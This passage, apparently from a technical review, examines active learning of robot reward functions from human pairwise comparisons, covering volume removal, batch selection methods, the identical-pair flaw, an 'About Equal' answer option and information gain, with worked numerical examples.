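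Some of these gaps would be tolerable if they were bounded. Golovin and Krause show that if each chosen question is expected to remove at least half as much volume as the best available question, the robot needs at most twice as many questions for the same guarantee. They also cover small absolute errors, such as those from sampling, which add up over the questions. Sadigh gives no such bound for the search over car controls. *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (2016) bounds the effect of a wrong prior on the measure itself, proving that replacing one prior with another changes the volume removed by a given set of answers by at most the distance between the priors.

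### The driving simulation

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated road with two cars and five features. The first feature is largest when the car is at the edge of the road and falls rapidly with distance from it. The second does the same for the edges of the lane. The third is the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, and the fourth measures the car's heading relative to the road. The fifth penalises closeness to the other car, using a bell-shaped function that extends further along that car's direction of travel than across it. A car a few metres behind the other therefore counts as closer than one the same distance to the side.

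A program simulated the user by comparing trajectories according to known weights. The dissertation describes it as an ideal user, so the experiment did not test how well the method works when people make mistakes. Success was measured by alignment averaged over the whole posterior, the version that Mirenzi and Admoni later recommended. This average starts at 0 because the initial distribution is symmetric.

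The first baseline, which Sadigh calls non-active, picks a scenario at random, draws two sets of weights from the current distribution and shows the best trajectory for each. This baseline is stronger than choosing trajectories at random, because both options come from weights that are still plausible. It resembles the first rule of Wilson and colleagues, who compared trajectories from two sampled policies. The second baseline uses the volume-removal score but searches a fixed sample of comparisons instead of constructing new ones.

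Volume removal with constructed trajectories achieved significantly higher alignment than both baselines. Paired t-tests gave t = 122.4 against the non-active method and t = 35.4 against the fixed sample, each with 1,999 degrees of freedom. The average lead was about 2.7 standard deviations of the paired differences over the non-active method and 0.8 over the fixed sample. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing comparisons by their score, and constructing them added less.

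The p-values, all below 0.0001, are probably too low. The tests used 2,000 pairs of results, which would fit ten runs of 200 questions with a pair recorded after each question. If so, the pairs are not independent, because alignment after 51 questions depends heavily on alignment after 50. The leads are large enough that the order of the methods is probably right, but ten runs would be a small sample of possible drivers and roads.

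After 200 questions, the distribution for each of the five weights had concentrated close to that weight's true value. The learned weights penalised driving near the edge of the road, strongly rewarded aligning the car's heading with the road and slightly rewarded keeping to the speed limit.

In another experiment, Sadigh let the methods choose feature differences directly, without having to find trajectories that produced them. The methods generally learned better than when they had to produce real trajectories, and choosing actively still helped. However, constructing comparisons no longer had an advantage over searching a fixed sample. A sample can cover a space of five feature differences fairly well, and searching it cannot get stuck on a local peak. The advantage of construction therefore depends on how hard it is to cover the useful feature differences by sampling trajectories. Bıyık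 and Sadigh returned to sampling a year later, with a pool of 500,000 pairs.

### Ten comparisons with real people

Sadigh and colleagues also ran a usability study to test whether people could use the method to obtain a reasonable driving style. The study did not compare volume removal with other selection rules. Each participant answered ten comparisons. The robot started from a reference distribution of weights instead of a uniform one so that it could adapt to the person within that number of answers.

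The study could not measure alignment because nobody knows a participant's true weights. Instead, participants used a seven-point scale to rate driving trajectories that were optimal for three sets of weights: the ones the robot had learned from their answers, a slightly altered version, and a heavily altered version. The heavily altered weights provided a basic check that the learned driving style was better than a substantially different one. The slightly altered weights provided a harder test, of whether any small change would be an improvement.

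Participants preferred the driving produced by their learned weights. However, most of them had very similar weights, which Sadigh's dissertation attributes to the limited features and simulator. Sadigh concludes that the study does not yet show that people can use the method to personalise a car. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) followed up on this explanation by testing, with 15 licensed drivers, whether adding features learned by a neural network would improve predictions of their choices. Each driver answered 100 actively chosen comparisons, ten times as many as in the 2017 study, and another 75 comparisons, the same for every driver, that were used to test the predictions.

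The shared starting distribution may also have contributed to the similarity. Ten answers provide at most ten bits of information, so the final weights may have stayed close to where they began. Participants may have liked the learned style mainly because the starting distribution already described sensible driving. The ratings cannot rule this out because participants did not rate driving based on the starting weights alone.

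## Choosing comparisons in batches (2018 to 2024)

Volume removal is slow. Bıyık and Sadigh timed it in 2018 on five simulated tasks, and the robot took between 79 and 189 seconds to choose each comparison. Even at 79 seconds each, choosing 150 comparisons would take 3.3 hours of computing while a person waits.

The solution was to choose ten comparisons at once. The robot samples weights, picks a batch of ten comparisons, collects the answers and only then updates its distribution over the weights. Ten people who want the same thing from the robot can also answer one comparison each at the same time. But the robot chooses the tenth comparison before it has the answers to the first nine, so it usually needs more answers in total.

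### Why the ten best comparisons are nearly the same

The robot picks from a query pool of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and calculates each pair's feature difference ψ once. The volume-removal score changes smoothly with ψ, so in such a large pool the best comparison has many close neighbours that score almost as well. If the robot takes the ten highest scorers, their cuts may nearly coincide, and it could predict most of the other nine answers from the first.

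The coffee-carrying arm gives a small example of the problem. Suppose the robot has sampled the same four weight vectors as before, (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0), and has to choose a batch of three comparisons from six candidates.

| ψ | Score | Sampled weights that favour A |
|---|---|---|
| (−10, 10) | 0.47 | (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.9) |
| (−8, 8) | 0.45 | (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.9) |
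| (−9, 10) | 0.42 | (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.9) |
| (8, −4) | 0.24 | all except (0, 0.9) |
| (−4, 8) | 0.24 | all except (0.9, 0) |
| (7, −3) | 0.23 | all except (0, 0.9) |

The three highest scorers all split the vectors in the same way. If answers are free of error, the three together provide one bit, no more than the first does alone. Replacing the second and third with (8, −4) and (−4, 8) would provide two bits and identify the right vector, although each of these has a much lower score. (With noisy answers, a repeated question has some value because it helps to average out mistakes.)

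The value of a batch therefore has to be a joint one. Bıyık and Sadigh write it as an entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(I₁, I₂, …, I_b | w)

Each I is an answer and b is the size of the batch. To fit the rest of the 2018 paper, the formula has to be read as the uncertainty about the answers under the robot's current distribution over w. On that reading, the three near copies score one bit and the varied batch two, as they should. In standard notation, however, the formula means the uncertainty about the answers that remains once w is known. Answers are independent given w, so that quantity is a sum of separate terms, as *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) points out for classification. A batch of ten copies could then score as well as a varied one, and each term would be largest for two trajectories with equal reward.

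Joint entropy still gives credit for noise. Three pairs of identical trajectories would be worth three bits, because each answer would be a coin toss. Kirsch and colleagues subtract the part of the uncertainty that comes from noise:

joint information = H(I₁, …, I_b) − sum of the average H(Iᵢ | w)

This is the mutual information between the answers and the weights. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), the journal version of the 2018 work, uses it as its objective. Even this objective can select similar questions where answers are noisy, as *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows on a simple classification problem.

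Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible because even a shortlist of 200 comparisons has about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of ten.

### Four shortcuts

Bıyık and Sadigh tried four methods that need only each comparison's own score and feature difference. The simplest, greedy selection, takes the ten highest-scoring comparisons, even if some are nearly identical. The other three shortlist the 200 highest-scoring comparisons and are designed to choose a more varied batch from them.

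Medoid selection divides the shortlist into ten clusters of similar ψ and takes the medoid of each cluster, the member with the smallest average distance to the others. It uses the medoid rather than the cluster's average because the average might not match any real pair. Boundary medoid selection first keeps only the ψ on the shortlist's convex hull and then clusters them, which pushes the chosen comparisons further apart.

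Neither method uses the scores again once it has the shortlist. In the example, medoid selection would group the first three candidates and pick (−9, 10), which lies between the other two but has the lowest score of the three.

Successive elimination keeps using the scores. It finds the two closest feature differences on the shortlist, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until only the batch remains. With the six candidates, it takes three steps:

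1. The closest two are (−10, 10) and (−9, 10), at a distance of 1. It removes (−9, 10).
2. The closest two are now (8, −4) and (7, −3), at a distance of 1.4. It removes (7, −3).
3. The closest two are now (−10, 10) and (−8, 8), at a distance of 2.8. It removes (−8, 8).

That leaves (−10, 10), (8, −4) and (−4, 8), the batch that identifies the right vector.

### A pessimistic guarantee

For batches of size b, Bıyık and Sadigh prove a version of Sadigh's theorem that allows b ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best strategy, instead of ln(1/ε). If the best strategy takes 10 questions, batches of 10 raise the number needed to guarantee removing 95% of the volume that the best strategy removes from about 30 to about 300.

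The proof works because the batch always includes the highest-scoring comparison in the pool. Greedy selection takes it first, and successive elimination can't remove it because that method only drops the lower-scoring comparison of a pair. Each batch therefore does at least as well as one well-chosen question. Bıyık and Sadigh then assume that the other b − 1 answers remove nothing, which they call pessimistic. This assumption is nearly true only if those answers were almost certain in advance. The bound is the same for greedy selection and successive elimination, so it doesn't show whether diversity helps. It doesn't cover either medoid method, since both can drop the highest-scoring comparison.

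### Speed, and what it came from

The four batch methods took about 4 to 6 seconds per comparison. Their speeds hardly differed, which suggests that sampling the weights and scoring the pool took most of the time and spreading out the comparisons within each batch took very little.

| Task | Seconds per question, one at a time | Seconds per question, successive elimination | Seconds per batch of ten |
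|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177 | 4.1 | 41 |
| Driving up a hill | 96 | 3.8 | 38 |
| Swimming | 189 | 4.1 | 41 |
| Tossing a ball | 149 | 3.9 | 39 |

The times are not directly comparable, because the one-at-a-time method searched the continuous space of trajectories while the batch methods searched the pool. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this difference, and the last column gives a rough idea of how much it matters. A robot that chose single questions from the same pool would have to sample and score before each one, so it would take about as long per question as the batch methods took per batch. For driving, switching to the pool would cut the time per question from 79 seconds to about 55, and spreading that work over ten questions would account for the rest of the reduction. For swimming, switching to the pool would account for a larger share of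 the reduction, cutting the time from 189 seconds to about 41.

The difference also affects the learning results. One-at-a-time selection did poorly on the spacecraft-landing and ball-tossing tasks, even though it chose each question using all the answers so far. Bıyık and Sadigh think its search got stuck on local maxima, which would make these two results evidence against the search rather than against asking one question at a time.

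The cleanest test of the four batch methods used an artificial linear system whose controls are the features, so any feature difference within range is equally easy to produce. A simulated user with logistic noise answered the questions. One-at-a-time selection learned the most per answer, followed by successive elimination, boundary medoids, medoids, greedy selection and random choice. The three methods that spread out their questions were significantly better than greedy selection, and successive elimination was significantly better than medoids. The other differences between batch methods were less certain (p < 0.13). The significance tests pooled nine correlated points from each of ten runs, so the order of methods ranked next to each other is uncertain.

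### Ten people and 150 comparisons

Ten people then answered 150 comparisons for each of the driving and tossing tasks, all chosen by successive elimination. In the driving task, eight had similar weights, as in Sadigh's study. Of the other two, one would rather hit the other car than leave the road, and one regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The posterior for these two was also more spread out. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving.

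Participants' preferences differed more in the tossing task because they could choose which of two baskets to aim for. Three preferred the nearer basket and the others the farther one. Some of those who wanted the farther basket preferred a long throw that missed over one that landed in the nearer basket, since the long throw was at least an attempt. Others were unsure how to judge a ball that fell between the baskets, and their weights stayed uncertain. About 100 answers were enough for reasonable results in this task.

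The study shows that the method can learn different rewards from different people, which the 2017 study could not show. However, everyone answered questions chosen by the same method, and Bıyık and Sadigh judged the learned behaviour by eye. The study did not measure how well the weights predicted new choices, or how many answers another method would have needed.

### Trading score against diversity with a determinant

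Successive elimination has no setting for how much diversity is worth. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, introduced one. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets of a collection, under which similar items rarely occur together. The probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of a matrix L with one row and one column for each item in it:

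Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ^γ Sᵢⱼ qⱼ^γ

Here qᵢ is the score of comparison i, and γ sets how much the scores count. Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of two comparisons, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their feature differences and σ sets how far apart two comparisons must be to count as different. For a batch of two with γ = 1, the determinant is

q₁² q₂² (1 − S₁₂²)

Higher scores increase it, and greater similarity reduces it, down to zero. Suppose the arm has already chosen (−10, 10), with a score of 0.47, and σ is 4. Three candidates for the second question compare as follows.

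| Second question | Score | Similarity to (−10, 10) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−9, 10) | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.0024 |
| (−8, 8) | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.0176 |
| (8, −4) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.0127 |

The closest copy is rejected despite its high score. But the selected question, (−8, 8), has exactly the same cut as the first question and differs only in length. With σ = 8, its determinant falls to 0.0053 and (8, −4) is selected instead.

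The example also shows a problem with measuring similarity by distance, which affects the medoid methods and successive elimination too. If the pool contained (10, −10), which is the first question with the two trajectories swapped, its similarity to the first question would be almost zero and its determinant would be 0.0488, higher than any in the table. The batch would then contain the same question twice.

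The batch with the largest determinant is the most probable. Finding it is NP-hard, so the robot builds a batch greedily, each time adding the comparison that increases the determinant most. Bıyık and colleagues also devised a slower method with a better guarantee. It did at least as well as the greedy method in 93% of tests with batches of three and 97% with batches of twenty, but they used the greedy method because it was faster.

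They tested the method on the linear system, driving, tossing, and a robot arm that had to reach an object without hitting an obstacle. The pool held 100,000 comparisons, and the simulated users made no mistakes. For each task, they used 100 random sets of weights to tune γ and another 100 to test the method. After 30 comparisons, the determinantal method had significantly higher alignment than all four 2018 methods on every task, except that it tied with successive elimination on the linear system.

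Tuning γ made little difference, and the value chosen for driving was 0. At that value the scores only determine which 200 comparisons reach the shortlist, and the method then just spreads the batch out. The guarantee also no longer holds. Bıyık and colleagues' proof of the same bound as in 2018 assumes that the first comparison added always has the highest score, but when γ = 0 all comparisons tie for the first pick, so any of them could be added first.

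### The 2024 comparison

The journal version repeated the experiments with mutual information instead of volume removal as the score, 500,000 comparisons in each pool, and γ fixed at 1. It replaced the linear system and the hill with the robot arm. On each task, 100 simulated users each answered 60 comparisons without error, or 90 for landing the spacecraft, which has six features. The determinantal method was significantly better than all the others on every task except landing the spacecraft, where successive elimination came first. The 2018 methods ranked in the same order as before. These results are more reliable than those of 2018 because they come from ten times as many simulated users and because the significance tests use one figure per user, the area under the alignment curve.

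Biyik and colleagues also tried to maximise the joint information directly with simulated annealing, a randomised search, which came third overall behind the determinantal method and successive elimination. They stopped the annealing when it had used as much time as the slowest of their own methods, so the result doesn't show that diversity is a better goal than joint information. The 2024 tests also left out a stronger method that was already available. Kirsch and colleagues build a batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the joint information most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best batch's information. This requires considering every combination of answers, but ten comparisons have only 1,024. For a shortlist of 200 and 1,000 sampled weights, even the last addition takes only about 200 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a current computer.

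Choosing comparisons in batches took about 3 to 4 seconds per comparison, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when choosing them one at a time. For the robot arm, the one-at-a-time search was too slow to finish in a reasonable time. In Biyik and colleagues' plot of learning over the first four minutes, the determinantal method is clearly ahead. Four minutes is enough to choose about 70 comparisons with this method, but only one to six with the one-at-a-time method. However, simulated users answer instantly, while real people need time to watch two trajectories, which would narrow the gap.

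They also varied the batch size. Larger batches cut the time per question but reduced what the robot learned from each answer. Early answers are the most informative, so both papers suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later.

### Batches since 2025

Some recent systems still ignore overlap within a batch. *UBP2* (2026) scores each pair of trajectory segments using the predictions of several reward networks and takes the highest-scoring pairs, which is greedy selection again. *SENIOR* (2025) addresses a different problem with uncertainty scores, which can be high for segments in which the robot hardly moves and people have nothing to judge. It keeps the pairs with the most visible motion, then those in which the robot doesn't linger around one state. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) combines uncertainty with trajectory diversity, as the 2018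 methods did, to learn objectives for a controller that plans ahead. With 20 chosen comparisons, its controller came close to one learned from 280.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a determinant differently. They start with a matrix V that is a multiple of the identity matrix and add ψψᵀ for each comparison in the batch. At each step they pick the comparison that most increases the determinant of V, which is known as D-optimal design. For example, with two features and V starting at twice the identity matrix, the determinant is 4. Adding a comparison with ψ = (2, 0) raises it to 12. Repeating that comparison would raise it to 20, but adding one with ψ = (0, 2) would raise it to 36. Swapping the two trajectories in a comparison changes ψ to −ψ, which produces the same matrix, so this criterion avoids the problem of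 mirrored questions.

It has a different gap, because V takes no account of what the robot already believes about the weights. A long ψ in a new direction scores well even if the answer is obvious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that such comparisons contribute little information. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues don't correct for this, because the plain matrix is cheaper to update. (*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests a version that does, for language-model rewards.)

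The robot first collects pairs of trajectories without asking any questions, and stops when the determinant has grown by a set factor. It then asks about a selection of the pairs, and people can answer these questions in parallel. The batch ends early once the selection is as informative by this measure as asking about every pair. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this method reached the highest reward of the three versions tested and needed far fewer comparisons. The preferences came from the task's reward function rather than from people.

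Faster updates may remove one reason for batches, the wait between questions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, went back to choosing one comparison at a time, for rewards computed by a neural network. They represent uncertainty with a bell-shaped distribution over 200 numbers that control the network, and update it after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing estimate. The filter uses only the newest answer, whereas the rival methods had to retrain on all of them. Across 60 simulated comparisons on each of 12 tasks, training was about 5 times faster than with an ensemble of five networks, and more than 40 times faster than with a Markov chain that sampled the network's last layer. Batches would still save time when several people answer at once, because Zhou and Biyik need each answer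 before they can choose the next question.

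## Trivial and hard comparisons under volume removal (2019)

Bıyık and Sadigh likened volume removal to uncertainty sampling, which asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. An answer can be hard to predict because the robot doesn't know the person's weights, or because the person has no preference between the two trajectories. In the second case, the robot learns very little from the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that volume removal fails to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Under the logistic choice model, it gives the highest possible score to a comparison between a trajectory and an exact copy of itself.

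### Why an identical pair gets the top score

The robot works with a sample of M weight vectors. For each possible answer, it adds up the probability of that answer across the sample and squares the total. It then picks the comparison with the smallest sum of squares:

minimise Σ over answers ( Σ over sampled w of P(answer | w) )²

Let p be the average probability of answer A across the sample. The two totals are then Mp and M(1 − p), and the sum of their squares is

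M²(p² + (1 − p)²) = M²(1 − 2p(1 − p))

This is smallest when the expected share of volume removed, 2p(1 − p), is largest.

The score depends only on p, the predicted split of answers, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. If the two trajectories are identical, ψ is zero, so the model assigns each answer a probability of 0.5 whatever the weights are, and the comparison gets the maximum score. The theorem also covers questions with more than two options. With K trajectories, the maximum is 1 − 1/K, and K copies of one trajectory reach it.

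A robot that showed only pairs of identical trajectories would therefore satisfy Sadigh's theorem and learn nothing. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, acknowledges that the theorem has little bearing on learning.

### Four comparisons and their scores

Suppose the robot has narrowed the weights down to four equally likely vectors and can choose from four comparisons.

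| Comparison | Probability of answer A under each vector | Average | Volume score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Near-identical pair | 0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Clear even split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Clear three-to-one split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.725 | 0.40 |

The top three tie, although the robot would learn very different amounts from them. Each vector starts with a probability of 25%. The identical pair leaves all four at 25%. If the person answers A to the near-identical pair, two vectors rise to 26% and two fall to 24%. The same answer to the clear even split raises two vectors to 47.5% and lowers the other two to 2.5%.

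The three-to-one split is also informative. An answer of B, which has a probability of 27.5%, would raise the fourth vector's probability to 86%, and an answer of A would lower it to 1.7%. Yet this comparison scores 0.40, so a robot using volume removal would instead show the person the same trajectory twice.

The reason becomes clear if the score is split into two parts. Write pᵢ for the probability of answer A under vector i. Then

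2p(1 − p) = 2 × variance of the pᵢ + average of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance is large when different weights predict different answers, a disagreement that the person's answer could help resolve. The other term reflects noise, since it is large when the person would choose almost at random whichever weights are right.

| Comparison | Part from disagreement | Part from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | 0 | 0.5 |
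| Near-identical pair | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| Clear even split | 0.405 | 0.095 |
| Clear three-to-one split | 0.304 | 0.095 |

Volume removal adds the two parts together, so noise can make up for a complete lack of disagreement. (Information gain, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues proposed instead, subtracts the uncertainty due to noise.)

### A slip in the published proof

The objective averages the probabilities over the weights and then squares them, but one line of the 2019 proof squares each probability before averaging. With two answers, that line gives only the noise part. By that measure, the identical pair would score higher than the clear even split (0.5 against 0.095), but Bıyık and colleagues then give an example, much like the table above, in which the two kinds of comparison tie.

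The conclusion still holds because the proof uses only the fact that if K probabilities sum to one, their squares sum to at least 1/K. Averaged probabilities also sum to one, so the maximum is still 1 − 1/K and identical trajectories still reach it.

The slip does affect whether trivial comparisons are the only global solution. The 2019 paper calls the trivial comparison "the global solution". The journal version correctly changes this to "a global solution" but keeps the faulty line. Bıyık's 2022 dissertation also keeps the line, although an appendix correctly derives the score 2P(A)P(B) from the averaged probabilities.

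### Why the method still worked

Volume removal had performed well in simulations before anyone reported this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues attribute that performance to the robot's gradient search, which stops at a local peak. That peak may be a useful comparison even though a useless one scores as high or higher.

The coffee-carrying arm shows how this can happen. With the four weight vectors from the earlier examples, (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0), a search starting at ψ = (4, −2) begins with an average probability of 0.67 for answer A, which gives a score of 0.44. If the robot can adjust ψ freely, steepest ascent leads to about (3.1, −3.1), where the average probability is 0.5 and the score is also 0.5. The search stops there, at a comparison that separates the vectors fairly well, and never gets near ψ = 0. In this case it hasn't stopped at a lower peak, because the identical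 pair also scores 0.5.

Another explanation, which the 2019 paper doesn't discuss, is that the theorem applies to the logistic probabilities, but Sadigh and colleagues (2017) and Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) used the simpler factor min(1, exp(I w·ψ)). With this factor, an identical pair removes nothing and scores 0, because no weights contradict either answer.

The simpler factor also ranks the other comparisons sensibly. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a reward difference of 2.9, and a probability of 0.52 to a difference of 0.08. The original score, the smaller of the two shares removed, is then as follows.

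| Comparison | Score with logistic probabilities | Score with the simpler factor |
|---|---|---|
| Clear even split | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Clear three-to-one split | 0.275 | 0.24 |
| Near-identical pair | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Identical pair | 0.50 | 0 |

An approximation meant to speed up sampling therefore happened to fix the score. If the early experiments scored comparisons with this factor, as their algorithms are written, identical pairs were never a global optimum, and the method did not depend on local optima to avoid them. The flaw occurs in the version with exact logistic probabilities, which the 2019 paper uses. The difference matters to anyone who uses volume removal as a baseline. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) still lists it alongside information gain as an existing measure of how informative a question is.

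Local optima also cannot explain results from a query pool, because the robot scores every comparison in the pool and picks the best. The pool offers some protection against the trivial comparison, since two trajectories generated from random actions are almost never identical. But it may contain nearly identical pairs, which score almost as well.

### From identical pairs to hard ones

When ψ is short, the predicted split is close to even whatever the direction of ψ. If m is the average reward difference over the robot's current distribution, the volume score is approximately

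0.5 − m²/8

With an average difference of 0.2, the score is 0.495. A comparison with a long ψ can match that only if its cut divides the weights almost evenly.

Sampling gives short comparisons a further advantage. Before the first question, the uniform distribution over the unit ball is symmetric, so for every w that favours A there is an opposite w that favours B by the same amount. Every comparison in the pool therefore has a true score of exactly 0.5, and only the accidents of sampling separate them. Take a comparison for which half the weights give A a probability of 0.95 and half give it 0.05. In a sample of 100 weight vectors, the average will typically miss 0.5 by about 0.045, which costs 0.004 of the score. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 instead, the typical miss is 0.002 and the cost is below 0.00001. (In a large pool some long comparisons will balance well by luck, so the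 robot won't always pick a short one.)

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the result with a household robot that picks up plates. The robot has to learn how fast to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 m/s starts out equally likely. It asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. An error-free answer would rule out half the speeds, but a person watching can't see the difference. In the journal version, a car asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph.

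The robot could halve the range without asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. Suppose the reward is −0.1 times the squared distance from the person's ideal speed, which is linear in two features, speed and speed squared. Someone whose ideal is 3 m/s would pick 4.9 over 5.1 with a probability of only 0.52. Offering 2 or 8 m/s would divide the range at the same place, since the midpoint is also 5, but the same person would pick 2 with a probability of 0.92. Both questions have a volume score of 0.5, so the robot has no reason to choose the easier one.

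Wider spacing stops helping as the robot narrows down the person's ideal speed. After three correct answers to halving questions, the ideal must lie between 2.5 and 3.75 m/s, so the next halving question needs a midpoint of 3.125. The widest pair with this midpoint is 0 and 6.25. The person can easily tell these speeds apart, but they are almost equally far from the ideal of 3, so the person chooses the better one with a probability of only 0.54.

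A question can therefore be hard for two reasons. The trajectories may look alike, which the robot can avoid by choosing a longer ψ. Or they may look different but be worth about the same to this person, which is harder to avoid because the person's weights are unknown. The logistic model treats both cases alike, since w·ψ is close to zero in each.

A participant's comment in a user study may reflect either form. Bıyık describes 15 people who taught a real robot arm to reach a goal, each with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal comparisons. One of them found the comparison questions tricky to understand and suggested that the robot should point out which trajectory was better at avoiding a collision. Bıyık takes this as a sign that volume removal can produce extremely difficult questions, though a single remark is weak evidence.

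### An "About Equal" answer

One remedy is a third answer for people with no clear preference, like the one Holladay and colleagues offered in 2016. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" option to the logistic model, building on a model of indifference that Krishnan published in 1977. It has one new parameter, δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ))

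P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The three probabilities sum to one. The person now chooses trajectory A with probability one half when its reward exceeds trajectory B's by δ, rather than when the two rewards are equal. If δ is zero, "About Equal" has zero probability and the model reduces to the ordinary logistic model.

With three possible answers, the highest possible volume score rises to 2/3, and a comparison reaches it only if the robot assigns all three the same probability. Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1 in their simulations, so the person answers "About Equal" to an identical pair with probability 0.46 and picks each trajectory with probability 0.27. Because these probabilities are unequal, identical pairs are no longer a global optimum.

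They still score well, however. Suppose half the weights favour A by some amount and the other half favour B by the same amount.

| Reward difference | Picks the better one | Says "About Equal" | Picks the worse one | Volume score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical pair) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 1.3 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

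(For the identical pair, "better" and "worse" are just labels for the two copies.) The top score now goes to a comparison that separates the weights, but the person would answer it clearly and correctly only 58% of the time. The easiest question in the table scores lowest, below the identical pair.

Whether identical pairs stop being optimal also depends on δ. If δ is ln 2 (about 0.69), each of the three answers to an identical pair has a probability of exactly 1/3, and the trivial comparison is a global optimum again. The trivial comparison still outscores a perfectly clear halving question for any δ below ln 5 (about 1.61). The extra answer therefore removes the theorem's failure case for most values of δ, but it doesn't make the robot look for easy questions.

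The "About Equal" option does help the robot learn once it has asked a question. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers, because people could choose it instead of guessing. The researchers then tested whether fewer mistakes accounted for the whole benefit. With 100 simulated reward functions, they compared a robot that learned from "About Equal" answers with one that discarded them and removed those comparisons from the pool. Learning from these answers raised alignment in the driving, tossing and arm-reaching tasks, under both volume removal and information gain. The effect was very small in the linear system.

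A real robot would not know a person's threshold δ in advance, so Bıyık and colleagues also simulated 100 users with thresholds drawn at random between 0 and 2. The robot estimated δ along with the weights while choosing comparisons by information gain. It learned more slowly than a robot that knew each user's threshold, but faster than one that forced a choice every time.

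## Choosing comparisons by information gain (2019 to 2026)

Volume removal scores a comparison higher when it distinguishes between plausible weights, but also when it is hard to answer. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proposed replacing it with information gain, which scores only how well a comparison distinguishes between the weights. By 2026, Zhou and Biyik called information gain the state of the art for rewards with few weights.

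The rule measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Four equally likely weight vectors have an entropy of 2 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and an answer to a two-option question that is 95% certain has 0.29 bits.

The information gain of a comparison is the entropy of the weights now, minus their average entropy once the person has answered:

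gain = H(w) − average over answers of H(w | answer)

This quantity is also called the mutual information between the weights and the answer. In the clear even split from the last section, either answer raises the probability of two of the four vectors to 47.5% each and lowers that of the other two to 2.5% each. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.29, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

The idea of choosing data by information gain comes from the design of experiments, where Lindley proposed such a measure in 1956. MacKay applied it to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), which derives three criteria for choosing data, depending on what the data should provide information about. In 2005, Paninski cited uses in statistics, computer vision and machine learning.

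### The robot's uncertainty minus the person's

The entropy of the weights is awkward to compute, because it requires a probability density over a space with as many dimensions as there are features. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. It implies that

P(w | answer) / P(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer)

The gain is the average logarithm of the ratio on the left, so it is also the average logarithm of the ratio on the right. Splitting that logarithm into two parts gives

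gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would remain if the robot knew the weights. The answer has only two possible values, so the robot can compute both terms from choice probabilities alone.

Houlsby and colleagues built a selection rule on this form in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). In their classification tests, the rule needed fewer labelled examples on average than the rival methods to reach the same accuracy. It also clearly beat random choice on three preference problems the researchers made from datasets of numerical measurements.

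The four comparisons from the last section now score very differently.

| Comparison | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain (bits) | Volume score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Near-identical pair | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Clear even split | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Clear three-to-one split | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Under information gain, the identical pair drops from joint first to last, with a score of zero, the lowest possible. The three-to-one split, which volume removal ranked below the identical pair, is now a close second.

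### Easy questions come first

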